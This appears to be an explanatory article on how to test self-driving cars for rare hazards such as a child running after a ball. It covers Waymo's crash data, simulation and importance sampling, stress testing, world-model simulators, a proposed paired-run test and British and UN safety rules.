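School buses are common enough for this to be useful. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars encountered thousands of them every week, according to Blad, and the company later said it had received no citations since March. If "thousands" means 2,000 and the cars drove during about 25 school weeks between March and early November, they had 50,000 encounters without a citation, and the upper limit would be 6 citations per 100,000 encounters. That is reassuring, but a car can pass a bus illegally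 without anybody recording it, so the rate of illegal passes could be higher than the rate of citations. The encounters also include buses that had not stopped for children.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Driving has a *long tail* of very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a notable share of the risk. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a developer may be unable to make a car safe by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. He compared two imaginary worlds. In one, a car meets each of 100 kinds of hazard once per million miles on average. In the other, it meets each of 100,000 kinds once per billion miles on average.

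The total risk is the same. In both worlds, the car meets some hazard about once every 10,000 miles, or 1,000 times in 10 million miles. With only 100 kinds, those 1,000 encounters include each kind about ten times, so the engineers have almost certainly seen all of them. With 100,000 kinds, nearly every encounter is with something new, and after 10 million miles the engineers have seen only about 1% of the possible kinds. The general formula is:

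share of kinds seen = 1 − e^(−miles driven × rate per mile)

| Miles driven | 100 kinds, each once per million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% seen | 0.1% seen |
| 10 million | More than 99.99% | 1% |
| 200 million | Practically all | 18% |
| 1 billion | Practically all | 63% |
| 3 billion | Practically all | 95% |

If the engineers perfectly fix the car's response to every kind of event they have seen, risk falls by the shares in the table. After 10 million miles, it has almost disappeared in the first world but has fallen by 1% in the second. A fleet driving two million miles a week, the figure NHTSA reported in October 2025, would take 29 years to cover 3 billion miles, and a fleet driving ten times as much would take about three years.

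Nobody knows which world real roads resemble more closely, but a developer could get a good idea from its own records. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind = number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of surprises

In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the first 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, so the chance that the next would be of a new kind is about 99%. In the world with 100 kinds, that chance would be close to zero. The method works without knowing how many kinds exist, but the argument is less clear-cut when it comes to deciding consistently whether two surprises are of the same kind, which the method requires.

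A car with a broad rule, such as slowing down whenever something comes out of a hidden gap, can treat a ball and a frisbee as the same kind of hazard. If each such rule covers 1,000 of Koopman's 100,000 kinds, there are only 100 groups, and the car meets a hazard from each group once per million miles, as in the easier world. The number of different kinds of rare hazard therefore depends partly on the car. If a system can really generalize about children and the things they play with, engineers may need to see only one or two examples from each group.

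But they also need to know that a fix has worked for the whole group. After the June update, which was meant to improve the recognition of construction zones in general, the cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in under six weeks. Since a fix for closed lanes did not reliably extend to other closed lanes, it is hard to be confident that a fix for balls would extend to empty pushchairs.

In his argument, Koopman also treats every hazard as equally dangerous. Many surprises do no harm, and human drivers face the same many kinds of rare events. The argument shows that road testing alone may leave much of the risk undiscovered, but it doesn't show that self-driving cars are riskier than human drivers.

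### Crash figures for pedestrians

Waymo compares its crash record with estimates for human drivers. In the latest overall comparison, from September 2026, its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, as Rivers mentions. The latest available figure for pedestrians is from May, when *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the cars were 13 times safer than human drivers, according to Waymo's own data over 170 million miles. That is a reduction of about 92% if it means one-thirteenth as many crashes per mile.

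The comparison depends on how Waymo estimated the human rate, including whether the human drivers used similar streets at similar times. Neither article gives the number of crashes or a margin of error. Still, the estimate of the human rate would have to be 13 times too high to remove the difference, which seems unlikely. The figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars hit pedestrians much less often than human drivers do.

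A large reduction in pedestrian collisions is very weak evidence that self-driving cars anticipate hidden pedestrians. Suppose human drivers would have hit 100 pedestrians over the same distance, of whom 90 were in plain view long enough for an attentive driver to stop and 10 came out from behind something at the last moment. A self-driving car that never looks away might hit only three of the 90, and it might avoid half of the other 10 by braking quickly. That leaves eight collisions, a 92% reduction, even though the car never slowed down for anyone it could not detect. A car that anticipated hidden pedestrians well but was slightly worse with visible ones could have the same record.

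The overall figure would also barely change if the cars responded badly to a ball rolling into the road. If a ball preceded one in 500 of human drivers' collisions with pedestrians, and Waymo's cars were no better than people in those cases, the overall reduction would fall from 92% to about 91.8%.

Crash figures also leave out mistakes that don't lead to a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software over a fault that had let robotaxis drive past school buses while students were getting off. A child could have stepped in front of one, but Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions, so it did not worsen the company's crash record.

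## How engineers build tests for rare situations

Developers use closed tracks and computer simulations to recreate rare situations, such as a child running after a ball, because waiting for real examples on public roads would be slow and would put children at risk. Recreating a situation is fairly easy once somebody has thought of it, so much of the difficulty is in deciding which situations to test.

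### Choosing the scenarios

Waymo's collision avoidance testing draws on expert lists, crash records, near misses and the company's own driving. As Kusano and colleagues explain, the engineers started with a vocabulary for describing traffic: types of road user, where each one starts and finishes, their manoeuvres, and the signs and signals around them. They combined these terms into a long list of possible encounters, then removed any outside the operational design domain and any that could not end in a collision, such as two cars that approach each other and both turn right. They also considered conditions that make an encounter harder, such as a steep hill, a low sun or a parked vehicle that blocks the view.

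They then checked the list against national crash databases. These draw on police reports and later investigations, which contain little information about how people were moving just before the crash. A ball that came out two seconds ahead of a child could easily go unrecorded. To fill some of the gaps, Waymo uses dashcam footage and studies that use instruments to record volunteers' everyday driving, including near misses. WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, a set of simulated tests, includes some that a researcher based on public videos of crashes.

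When Waymo expanded from the suburbs around Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers used driving logs to help choose new tests. Conflicts were too rare in the logs to count, so the engineers counted circumstances that might lead to them. Places with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more common in San Francisco than in the suburbs, and San Francisco and central Phoenix had 34% more street parking than the suburbs. The engineers added tests in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, steps out from a double-parked vehicle or jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

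### From the test track to a score

Most of the tests begin on a closed track, such as the 113-acre site that Waymo calls Castle. A typical test goes through these steps:

1. Drivers and pedestrians rehearse with only one of them moving at a time, and mark the lines that nobody may cross.
2. They act out the encounter while a car records it with its sensors. A mannequin takes the place of a person if the encounter is too dangerous.
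3. Engineers load the recording into a simulator and change positions or speeds until a collision is likely.
4. They run the new driving software on the altered recording, with realistic computing delays.
5. They run NIEON, the attentive reference driver that serves as the pass mark, in the same scenario.

For encounters that are too fast or awkward to stage, such as those with trams, the engineers simulate the sensor data as well.

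The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more that were likely to cause serious injury. A collision counted as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated chance of one was at least 10% for an adult pedestrian or 1.5% for a child. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed, but not how many collisions it had.

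They also checked the simulator by repeating about 70 of the scenarios on a track, using soft mannequins that a car can hit without damage. To pass, the simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. This helps guard against a simulator that makes the car look safer than it is, but it covers only about one scenario in 200.

Every scenario calls for urgent braking or swerving, so the programme tests reaction and leaves out early caution. This can make more cautious software look worse. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of the software had more simulated collisions than an earlier one, even though Kusano and colleagues considered its behaviour more conservative. The earlier version had braked lightly for crossing pedestrians and passed close to them, whereas the new one braked harder and sooner. The new version still met the standard, so Waymo made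 no further changes.

Kusano and colleagues also measured how much their database had missed. They reviewed 419 cases from road testing in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that another road user would otherwise have started a collision. They had been listing scenarios for years, but the database had no suitable one for 106 of these cases, or 25%. The largest group of gaps involved ordinary maneuvers. In 46 of the 106 cases, vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in ways that the database didn't include.

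### The child dummy behind the parked cars

Euro NCAP, which rates ordinary new cars, runs a test much like the second half of the ball example, when the child runs into the road. The test is for automatic emergency braking, but a robotaxi could take it too. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy comes out from behind two parked vehicles, by day and at night, while the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph). The test team times the dummy so that a chosen part of the car's front would hit it if the car didn't brake.

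The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform in each of 36 combinations of speed, point of impact and lighting. The laboratory normally checks ten of them, chosen at random. A car earns full marks for stopping before it reaches the dummy and can earn partial marks for hitting it at a reduced speed.

The protocol describes the child as running, but the dummy moves at 5 km/h (3 mph), a brisk walk. The slower speed gives the car much more time to stop. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide passes 1 metre from the parked vehicles, the dummy crosses 1 metre beyond them, and the middle of the car would hit it. A sensor in the centre of the car, 2 metres behind the bumper, would have the dummy in view for about 1.4 seconds. With the quick, hard braking assumed for the earlier stopping distances, the car could just stop from 60 km/h without slowing beforehand. If the dummy ran at 3 metres per second,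 the car could stop only from about 27 km/h (17 mph).

A car can pass much of this test by reacting quickly. The test team keeps it at the set speed until one of its safety systems intervenes, and the score depends on the speed at impact. A car that would otherwise have approached the parked vehicles more slowly gets no credit for that.

Palao, of Euro NCAP, told Auto Express that some manufacturers had been tuning their systems to do well in Euro NCAP's tests "and not in real-world situations". Since 2026, Euro NCAP has therefore varied the test. The dummy may move up to 3 km/h faster, approach at an angle or start closer to the road. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds versions in which the dummy walks between the two parked vehicles or the vehicles swap places.

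These changes make it harder for a system that works only under exact test conditions to pass. But the changes are small, they account for a tenth of the points in the child test, and manufacturers can read the list of them. None of the changes listed for the child test includes a ball.

Adding a ball to a test that uses a child dummy would cost little. A laboratory could let an automated driving system (ADS) choose its own speed along a row of parked cars and compare four kinds of run: a ball followed by the dummy, the ball alone, the dummy alone, and neither. If the car is going more slowly when the dummy appears after a ball than when it appears without one, the car has responded to the ball. The runs with only a ball would show how the car behaves when no child follows, and the empty runs would show whether it drives slowly past all parked cars. The laboratory should run the four kinds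 in random order, so that neither the car nor its developers can predict which comes next.

### Estimating how often a rare crash happens

Waymo's 13,000 scenarios cannot give a crash rate, because the engineers did not weight them by how often they occur on the road. To estimate a rate, engineers can instead simulate ordinary traffic many times and count the crashes. The number of runs they need is roughly:

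runs = 1 / (chance of a crash per run × accepted error²)

To estimate the rate of a crash that happens once in a million runs, with an accepted error of 10%, engineers need 1 / (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million runs. These would produce about 100 crashes, a count that typically varies by about 10 by chance. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 10%, the engineers would need nearly four times as many runs. If each run covers 20 seconds, 100 million runs add up to 63 years of driving, and the engineers would have to start again whenever the software changed.

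*Importance sampling* makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that a child runs out in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, and that the car hits the child in one of every 100 runs in which this happens. The engineers can change the simulator so that a child runs out in half of all runs:

| | Ordinary traffic | Adjusted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs out | 1 run in 10,000 | 1 run in 2 |
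| The car hits a child who runs out | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Crashes per million runs | 1 | 5,000 |
| What each crash counts as | 1 crash | 1/5,000 of a crash |
| Runs needed for about 100 crashes | 100 million | 20,000 |

Each crash is counted as its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the adjusted traffic, which here is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. Both columns give the same crash rate, one in a million, but the adjusted simulation needs only 1/5,000 as many runs.

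The estimate depends on the assumption that a child enters the road in one run in 10,000. If the true figure for a street is one in 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low, and more runs will not correct it. The method also fails if the adjusted simulator leaves out something that happens in ordinary traffic. For example, if every simulated child runs straight across, the engineers will never count a crash in which the child turns back for the ball.

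### Teaching simulated traffic to misbehave

Traffic is hard to adjust for a test because a crash may depend on small decisions by several road users over many seconds. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained neural networks to work out which decisions to change, using *dense reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns from the rewards. Since nearly every moment of driving is safe, the program gets very little information about crashes. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, dense reinforcement learning removes the long periods in which everybody behaves as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light.

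The trained program then controls the simulated vehicles around the car under test. They drive normally most of the time, but at critical moments they are more likely than real drivers to do something dangerous. The program keeps track of the change in probability so researchers can still calculate a realistic crash rate.

Feng and colleagues tried this with a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a motorway test track and an urban one. The car drove on the physical tracks while its software received simulated traffic. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those rates, the 100 million runs would fall to between 1,000 and 100,000.

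This very large saving applies only to crashes that the traffic model can already produce. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, the data behind Mcity's simulations come from junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where sensors record the type, speed and direction of each road user. Traffic based on such records might include a child who runs into the road, but speeding up the simulation by 100,000 times would not add a ball rolling out first, because a ball is not a road user.

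Later work has tried to fit the tests to the individual car, since two cars can have different weaknesses. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to tests that adapt to the vehicle. Without such adaptation, most test runs in traffic that often exposes late braking may be wasted on a car that brakes well but misjudges cyclists.

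Researchers are also still working on the shortage of useful feedback. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes guiding the learning program with a *risk field*, a continuous measure of danger around the car, so that the program can learn from near misses as well as crashes. In the ball example, the measure would have to rise when the ball appeared, because a measure based only on the distance to visible people and vehicles would stay low until the child came out.

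### Searching for the likeliest crash

Sometimes engineers want an example of a crash more than an estimate of how often it happens, because they can use the example to find the fault. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a crash. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University and his colleagues described its use on self-driving cars in 2018. The search program needs no access to the inside of the driving software. It repeats these steps:

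1. Start a scenario, such as a car approaching a gap between parked vehicles.
2. At each moment, choose a disturbance, such as a change in the child's speed or an error in the sensor data.
3. Let the driving software respond.
4. Give the sequence a higher score if it ends in a crash and a lower one if its disturbances are improbable. If there is no crash, give some credit for coming close.
5. Use the scores to choose better disturbances next time.

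The penalty for improbable disturbances steers the search toward failures that might really happen. Without it, the search would find crashes that nobody could prevent, such as a child running into the side of the car as fast as an Olympic sprinter. Suppose a car hits a child who runs at 6 metres per second, which one child in 10,000 does. It also hits a child who runs at 3 metres per second if the sensors take an extra 0.3 seconds to detect her. If one child in ten runs that fast and the delay occurs one time in 50, this combination has a chance of 1 in 500. The search should return the combination because it is the likelier failure, and the engineers could then work on the delay.

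Engineers can also train the software on the failures found in testing. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) combines a search for failures with a driving program that learns by trial and error. Engineers then need new tests, because a car that passes a scenario it was trained on may have learned little beyond that scenario.

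Adaptive stress testing can find combinations of disturbances that no engineer would have tried, but someone still has to choose which disturbances to include. If the search can only change a child's speed and delay a sensor, it will never test what happens when a ball rolls into the road. It also looks only for crashes. If the car ignores a ball but brakes in time for the child, the run counts as a success even though the car missed the warning.

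Waymo leaves adaptive searches out of its collision avoidance programme because engineers cannot easily tell whether a new version of the software is better than the last if the tests change to suit each version. Kusano and colleagues say that Waymo looks for unknown failures in other parts of its testing. In one of them, the company runs new software on recordings of past drives, which covers far more miles than test cars could drive before each release.

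### Simulators that generate new scenes

Until recently, most driving simulators relied on scenes built by hand or recorded on the road. A simulator based on a recording can move the car a little to one side of the recorded route, but it can't produce a realistic picture of places the cameras never recorded. A *world model*, a neural network trained on large amounts of video, avoids this by generating the scene as the car drives. It has learned from the video how scenes tend to change, including when the viewer moves.

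Waymo (2026) describes a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, most of them presumably unrelated to Waymo's cars. Waymo then trained the model further to produce matching camera images and lidar data. When the driving software steers or brakes, the simulator generates what the sensors would detect next, and the cycle repeats.

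Engineers can control the simulator in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had not given way. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the positions of other road users. They can also describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with lidar data.

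A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the new model lets the company explore "situations that were never directly observed by our fleet". This helps with the ball example because Genie 3 was very probably trained on videos of children playing with balls, even if Waymo's cars have never recorded a child chasing one between parked cars. An engineer could ask for that scene, then for versions with a frisbee, a scooter or an empty pushchair.

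These scenes look convincing, but the evidence that they match real roads is weak. Waymo's announcement contains demonstrations but no measured comparison with real driving. A realistic picture of a ball does not establish that the car's sensors would detect a real one at the same distance. Lidar is a particular concern because the videos used to train Genie 3 contain no lidar data. Waymo had to teach the model to generate it, even for objects its sensors have probably never scanned, such as an elephant.

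Engineers could check the ball scene much more easily than the elephant scene. They could roll a real ball across a test track, send a dummy after it and generate the same scene in the simulator. If the car detected the ball at 30 metres on the track but at 50 metres in the simulator, the simulated test would be too easy. Waymo used track tests to check its older simulator in a similar way. It is harder to check whether the simulated child behaves realistically. Children in online videos may pause at the kerb more or less often than children on real streets, and engineers can't find out which by testing with a dummy on rails.

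A world model also cannot reliably estimate how often an event happens. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million on real roads. Virtual miles can reveal faults, but engineers cannot count them as real miles when applying the rule of three. A billion virtual miles without hitting a child would show how the car performs in the traffic the simulator generates.

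Developers may also use the same simulator for training and testing. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the generated worlds as places to train the driving software, while Waymo also calls them a safety benchmark. If software is trained and tested in similar generated scenes, it may learn quirks of the simulator that do not exist on the road.

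Waymo's driving VLM and its simulator may also miss the same hazards, because both draw on Google models that may have learned from some of the same material. If neither has learned that an empty dog lead could mean a dog in the road, the simulator is unlikely to generate that hazard unless an engineer asks for it, and the car is unlikely to anticipate it.

### Testing for what nobody listed

Every method so far relies on something that people have written down, recorded or trained. If a hazard is missing from the vocabulary, the traffic data and the engineers' requests, it will probably be missing from the tests too. This is a serious weakness because the remaining risk may be spread over a great many rare kinds of hazard.

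A program that generates test scenes can produce combinations that nobody listed, even if somebody listed all the parts. Suppose engineers describe a scene with ten features, such as the weather, the type of object and where it comes from, and each feature has five possible values. That gives nearly 10 million combinations. Testing all of them would take too long, but a well-chosen set of fewer than 100 scenes can include every pair of values from different features at least once. If snow makes the car misread a rolling object, one of those scenes should reveal it, but they could still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

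It can also be hard to decide what the car should do in a deliberately odd combination. Some cases are clear, such as not hitting an elephant, but in the rolling roadblock that a robotaxi tried to overtake in November 2026, the right response depended on knowing what the police wanted. A generator could easily have produced that scene, but an automatic score might have counted overtaking without a collision as a pass. Someone who understood the scene would have had to mark it as a failure.

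Random combinations also produce many nonsensical scenarios. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of objects could make their set of scenarios hundreds or thousands of times larger, and they prefer to test the perception system separately. Separate testing is reasonable for details such as the colour of a van, but it works less well for precursors, because the car should choose a different speed for a ball in the gutter than for a ball bouncing out of a gap, even if it recognises both perfectly.

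Engineers can also test a car on a kind of hazard that they deliberately left out of its training data and rules, such as anything to do with balls. This imitates an unforeseen situation, because the car was trained as if nobody had thought of balls. With 20 kinds of precursor, engineers could train four versions of the software and withhold a different five kinds from each, so that every kind would be new to one version.

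Suppose a car slows down for 90% of the hazard precursors it was trained on and 50% of those withheld from training. The 50% figure would be a much better guide to how the car will handle the next surprise. It would probably still be too optimistic, because somebody was able to think of the withheld hazards, and a truly unforeseen one may be stranger.

This kind of test is hard to run on a vision-language model because the model has already learned about balls from the web. Removing every mention of balls from its training data would be impractical, and training a new model without them would be very expensive. Engineers could instead use obscure or newly invented objects, such as a toy that came on the market after the model's training ended. An outside organisation should also keep the test secret, since developers who know which kinds of hazard will appear can prepare for them, and Euro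 NCAP's experience with manufacturers suggests that some would.

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which end-to-end driving systems broke rules or had collisions even in scenarios they were trained on. A small difference between a car's scores on familiar and withheld hazards is therefore reassuring only if both scores are good.

### Watching the cars after release

Only real driving supplies test scenarios that nobody has to imagine first. Developers can keep recording after they release a car, look for events the car did not predict and add them to the tests. Waymo did this in its review of 419 simulated collisions, but it relied on test drivers, who took over when they thought something was about to go wrong. A robotaxi has no test driver, so software has to pick out the recordings worth reviewing.

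Hard braking, contact with another object and calls to remote assistants are obvious signs of a mistake to look for in recordings of drives. Engineers would find many mistakes this way, but not most failures to respond to a ball, because if no child follows, the recording looks like a normal drive and nobody has a reason to watch it.

Software can also intervene while the car is driving. *ARGUS* describes a monitor that checks every path an end-to-end system plans and takes control if it predicts a collision, a missed stop signal or a dangerous standstill. In simulation with three driving systems, it prevented 64% of violations. Such a monitor can respond to an unfamiliar object without identifying it, as long as the perception system marks it as an obstacle. But the ARGUS monitor assumes that each detected pedestrian will keep the same speed and direction for the next three seconds. It makes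 no prediction about a child hidden behind a parked car, so it would not slow the car in case one followed a ball into the road.

To find warning signs that a car missed, engineers could have a large model search stored recordings for balls, pushchairs and other known precursors of hazards, and check whether the car slowed down. The model could spend minutes on each recording because it would not be controlling the car in real time. This would measure the car's response only to precursors that the larger model recognises.

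To find warning signs that nobody has listed, engineers could collect every recording in which a person suddenly came out of a hidden area and search the preceding ten seconds for anything that might have warned a driver. They would also need recordings of similar streets where nobody came out, to distinguish real warning signs from things that are simply common. If empty pushchairs appeared much more often in the first set, engineers could add them to the tests. This method can only find a warning sign after people have run out in front of the cars.

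## How to judge whether a car was careful enough

Waymo's June 2025 video shows dogs chasing a ball into the street and children chasing the dogs, much like the example critics had used for years. According to CleanTechnica, visibility is very poor, parked vehicles block much of the view, and the robotaxi brakes suddenly when it detects the first dog.

The braking is good evidence of a quick reaction, but it cannot show whether the car anticipated the children, because the dog is enough to explain it. A car whose software had no information about children would also brake for an animal running into its path, and would already have slowed down by the time the children arrived.

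The car's behavior between the appearance of the ball and the first dog would be more informative, but CleanTechnica mentions no braking in that interval and gives no speeds. Even if the car slowed down then, it may only have been avoiding the ball. A planner that brakes only to avoid the ball should speed up again once the ball has left the lane, whereas one that predicts that a child may follow should stay slow near the gap for a few more seconds.

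Waymo also chose which video to post. If one of its cars had passed a ball at full speed and no child had followed, nobody would have had a reason to share the recording.

Waymo's engineers could test whether the ball affected the car's speed. They could rerun the driving software with the ball deleted, stopping just before the first dog appears, and compare the speeds it chooses with and without the ball.

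### Running the same street twice

The same comparison works on a test track or in a simulator, as in the ball test suggested earlier. Engineers record the speed that the car chooses with and without the precursor, at a fixed point just before anybody could come into view:

response to the precursor = average speed without it − average speed with it

A car that passes the gap at 15 mph both with and without the ball may be safe, but it shows no response to the ball.

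This test needs far fewer runs than one that counts collisions, because every run produces a speed. A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

runs of each kind = 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

The standard deviation measures how much the speed varies from run to run. If the standard deviation is 2 mph, engineers can detect a 2 mph difference with about 16 runs of each kind, which they could complete in a day.

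A real difference in speed can be too small to help the child much. Under the earlier assumptions about a quick ADS, slowing from 25 to 24 mph shortens the stopping distance by about 0.8 metres, while slowing from 25 to 15 mph shortens it by more than 6 metres. Engineers should therefore report the result as a stopping distance as well as a speed.

They also need control objects, which should not make the car expect a person:

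| What appears | Should the car slow down for a hidden person? | What a wrong response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A ball bounces out of the gap | Yes | The software does not connect balls with children |
| A newly invented toy rolls out of the gap | Yes | It recognises only familiar precursors |
| A pigeon walks out of the gap | No | It expects a person behind anything that moves |
| A ball falls off a lorry ahead | No | It expects a child near any ball |

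The car may have to brake for the ball from the lorry simply because it is an obstacle, so testers should check whether the car stays slow afterwards. The new toy represents warning signs that are absent from the training data.

Control objects are rare on real streets, so the test should also count false alarms at ordinary gaps. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 gaps without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the car brakes needlessly at fewer than one gap in 1,000. With a gap every 6 metres, that is 18 kilometres of parked cars, or less than half an hour of driving at 25 mph.

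Human drivers should face the same scenes, but each volunteer can take part only once, because anyone who has just seen a ball will be ready for another. Their speeds would probably vary more than the car's. If the standard deviation were 4 mph, the same rule would require 64 volunteers who see the ball and 64 who don't.

Engineers can repeat the run with a car as often as they like, provided that the car doesn't learn from each one. New UN rules should help. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, reports that the rules don't allow an automated driving system to rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time.

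### Which parts already exist

Researchers have tried several parts of this test, mostly in simulation. In SENSE-VAD, the closest match to paired runs, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz matched clips of trouble between people with normal clips that differ only in the behaviour that signals trouble, so a program cannot succeed by recognising the street. They also kept three kinds of trouble out of the training clips, including a child who is temporarily hidden from the car.

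The programs tested in SENSE-VAD rate how abnormal each video frame is, but they do not choose a car's speed. The scoring also penalises anticipation. A frame counts as abnormal only once the trouble is unambiguous, for example when a child's path has clearly diverged from the guardian's. A program that raised its rating a second earlier, because the child had begun to pull away, would lose marks for a false alarm. This is reasonable in a test of whether software detects trouble that has already begun, but a test of anticipation should reward the early warning. The collection is also small, with one to five abnormal clips of each kind.

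Some of the studies described earlier come closer to measuring how a car drives. *OnCue* helps distinguish anticipation from general slowness, and *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel* limits needless braking. Researchers have also counted early braking by human drivers in a simulator.

None of these studies combines paired runs, control objects, unfamiliar precursors and a human comparison, so the full test is still only a proposal. Nobody has yet established how strongly a good driver would respond. Drivers' responses would also vary widely, from ignoring the ball to nearly stopping, so somebody would have to decide where in that range a car should fall. Lawmakers and regulators have been working on a broader version of that question.

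### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is already the legal benchmark for human driving. A person who drives below it commits the offence of careless driving, even if nobody gets hurt, and a court considers the circumstances the driver should have been aware of. The benchmark therefore covers how someone drives before a conflict with another road user arises.

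Applying it to a machine has proved difficult. According to the department's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

A car that ignored every ball could meet the average-driver standard if it avoided enough other crashes. Under the fault-based standard, the result would depend on whether a driver is to blame for hitting a child who runs out. Only the standard based on a competent and careful driver would clearly require the car to slow down before a child appeared.

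The Law Commissions found that everyone they consulted wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions differed beyond that. The Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers. When the government proposed the "careful and competent" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

A further call for evidence in 2025 produced no clear definition of such a driver, but people readily listed what one does, including anticipating hazards. The government has therefore defined the standard through behaviour. The third of its ten draft principles is that self-driving vehicles should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively", and the explanation covers both potential and existing hazards. The first principle requires them to follow the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, which already tells drivers to go slowly past ice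 cream vans because children may run out.

British driving test and vehicle approval officials have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would compare the car with a driver qualified to train as an examiner. An examiner watches the whole drive, and could fault a car for hurrying past parked vehicles even if nobody came out. But a ball will hardly ever roll into the road during an ordinary drive, so an examiner would have to stage this to find out whether the car responds.

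The draft calls for "timely and contextually appropriate" action without specifying how much a car should slow down. The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because too few self-driving cars operate in Britain to provide the data, some local crash records are unreliable, and nobody can count a car's crashes before it is authorised.

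These are good reasons not to use a crash target, but they don't apply to a paired test, which produces numbers before authorisation and needs no crashes. Requiring a minimum response to a staged precursor would give examiners something to measure under the third principle. That requirement would need a limit on false alarms, since one respondent warned that people might drive more aggressively around an automated vehicle they found too cautious.

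The principles are not yet final. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the finished statement should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

### Model drivers in the UN rules

UN Regulation 157 (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires them not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that engineers decide what is preventable by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver in three types of situation. Suryana and colleagues list these as another vehicle cutting in, the vehicle ahead leaving the lane, and the vehicle ahead braking. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

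The original model drivers do nothing until they identify a danger, then brake fully, so they test reaction, as NIEON does. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, argues that a reference driver should identify a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily intense response. Researchers have since proposed a model that allows for such defensive driving.

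Leaving early caution out of the simulation changes which collisions count as preventable. If engineers start the simulated driver at 25 mph in the parked van example, they will classify some collisions with the child as unpreventable, even though a driver who had already slowed to just under 15 mph would have avoided them.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" causes a similar difficulty. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* proposes using recorded data to decide which situations developers must consider. Judging foreseeability by how often something happens would suit motorway traffic well, but it might exclude a child following a ball, which nearly every driver can foresee even though it almost never appears in recordings.

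Regulation 157 does contain one rule about conduct before a conflict. The car must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead, which the copy on the legal database Lexploria gives as:

minimum distance = speed × minimum time gap

At 60 km/h (37 mph), the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle ahead, even when that vehicle is driving normally, in case it brakes. Regulators could write a similar rule for city streets that sets a maximum speed for each distance between the car and a row of parked vehicles. This would require general caution without requiring the software to understand that a child might follow a ball.

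Regulation 157 was written for roads where pedestrians are not allowed, so its models understandably leave them out. The UN now has broader rules for automated driving, consisting of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026.

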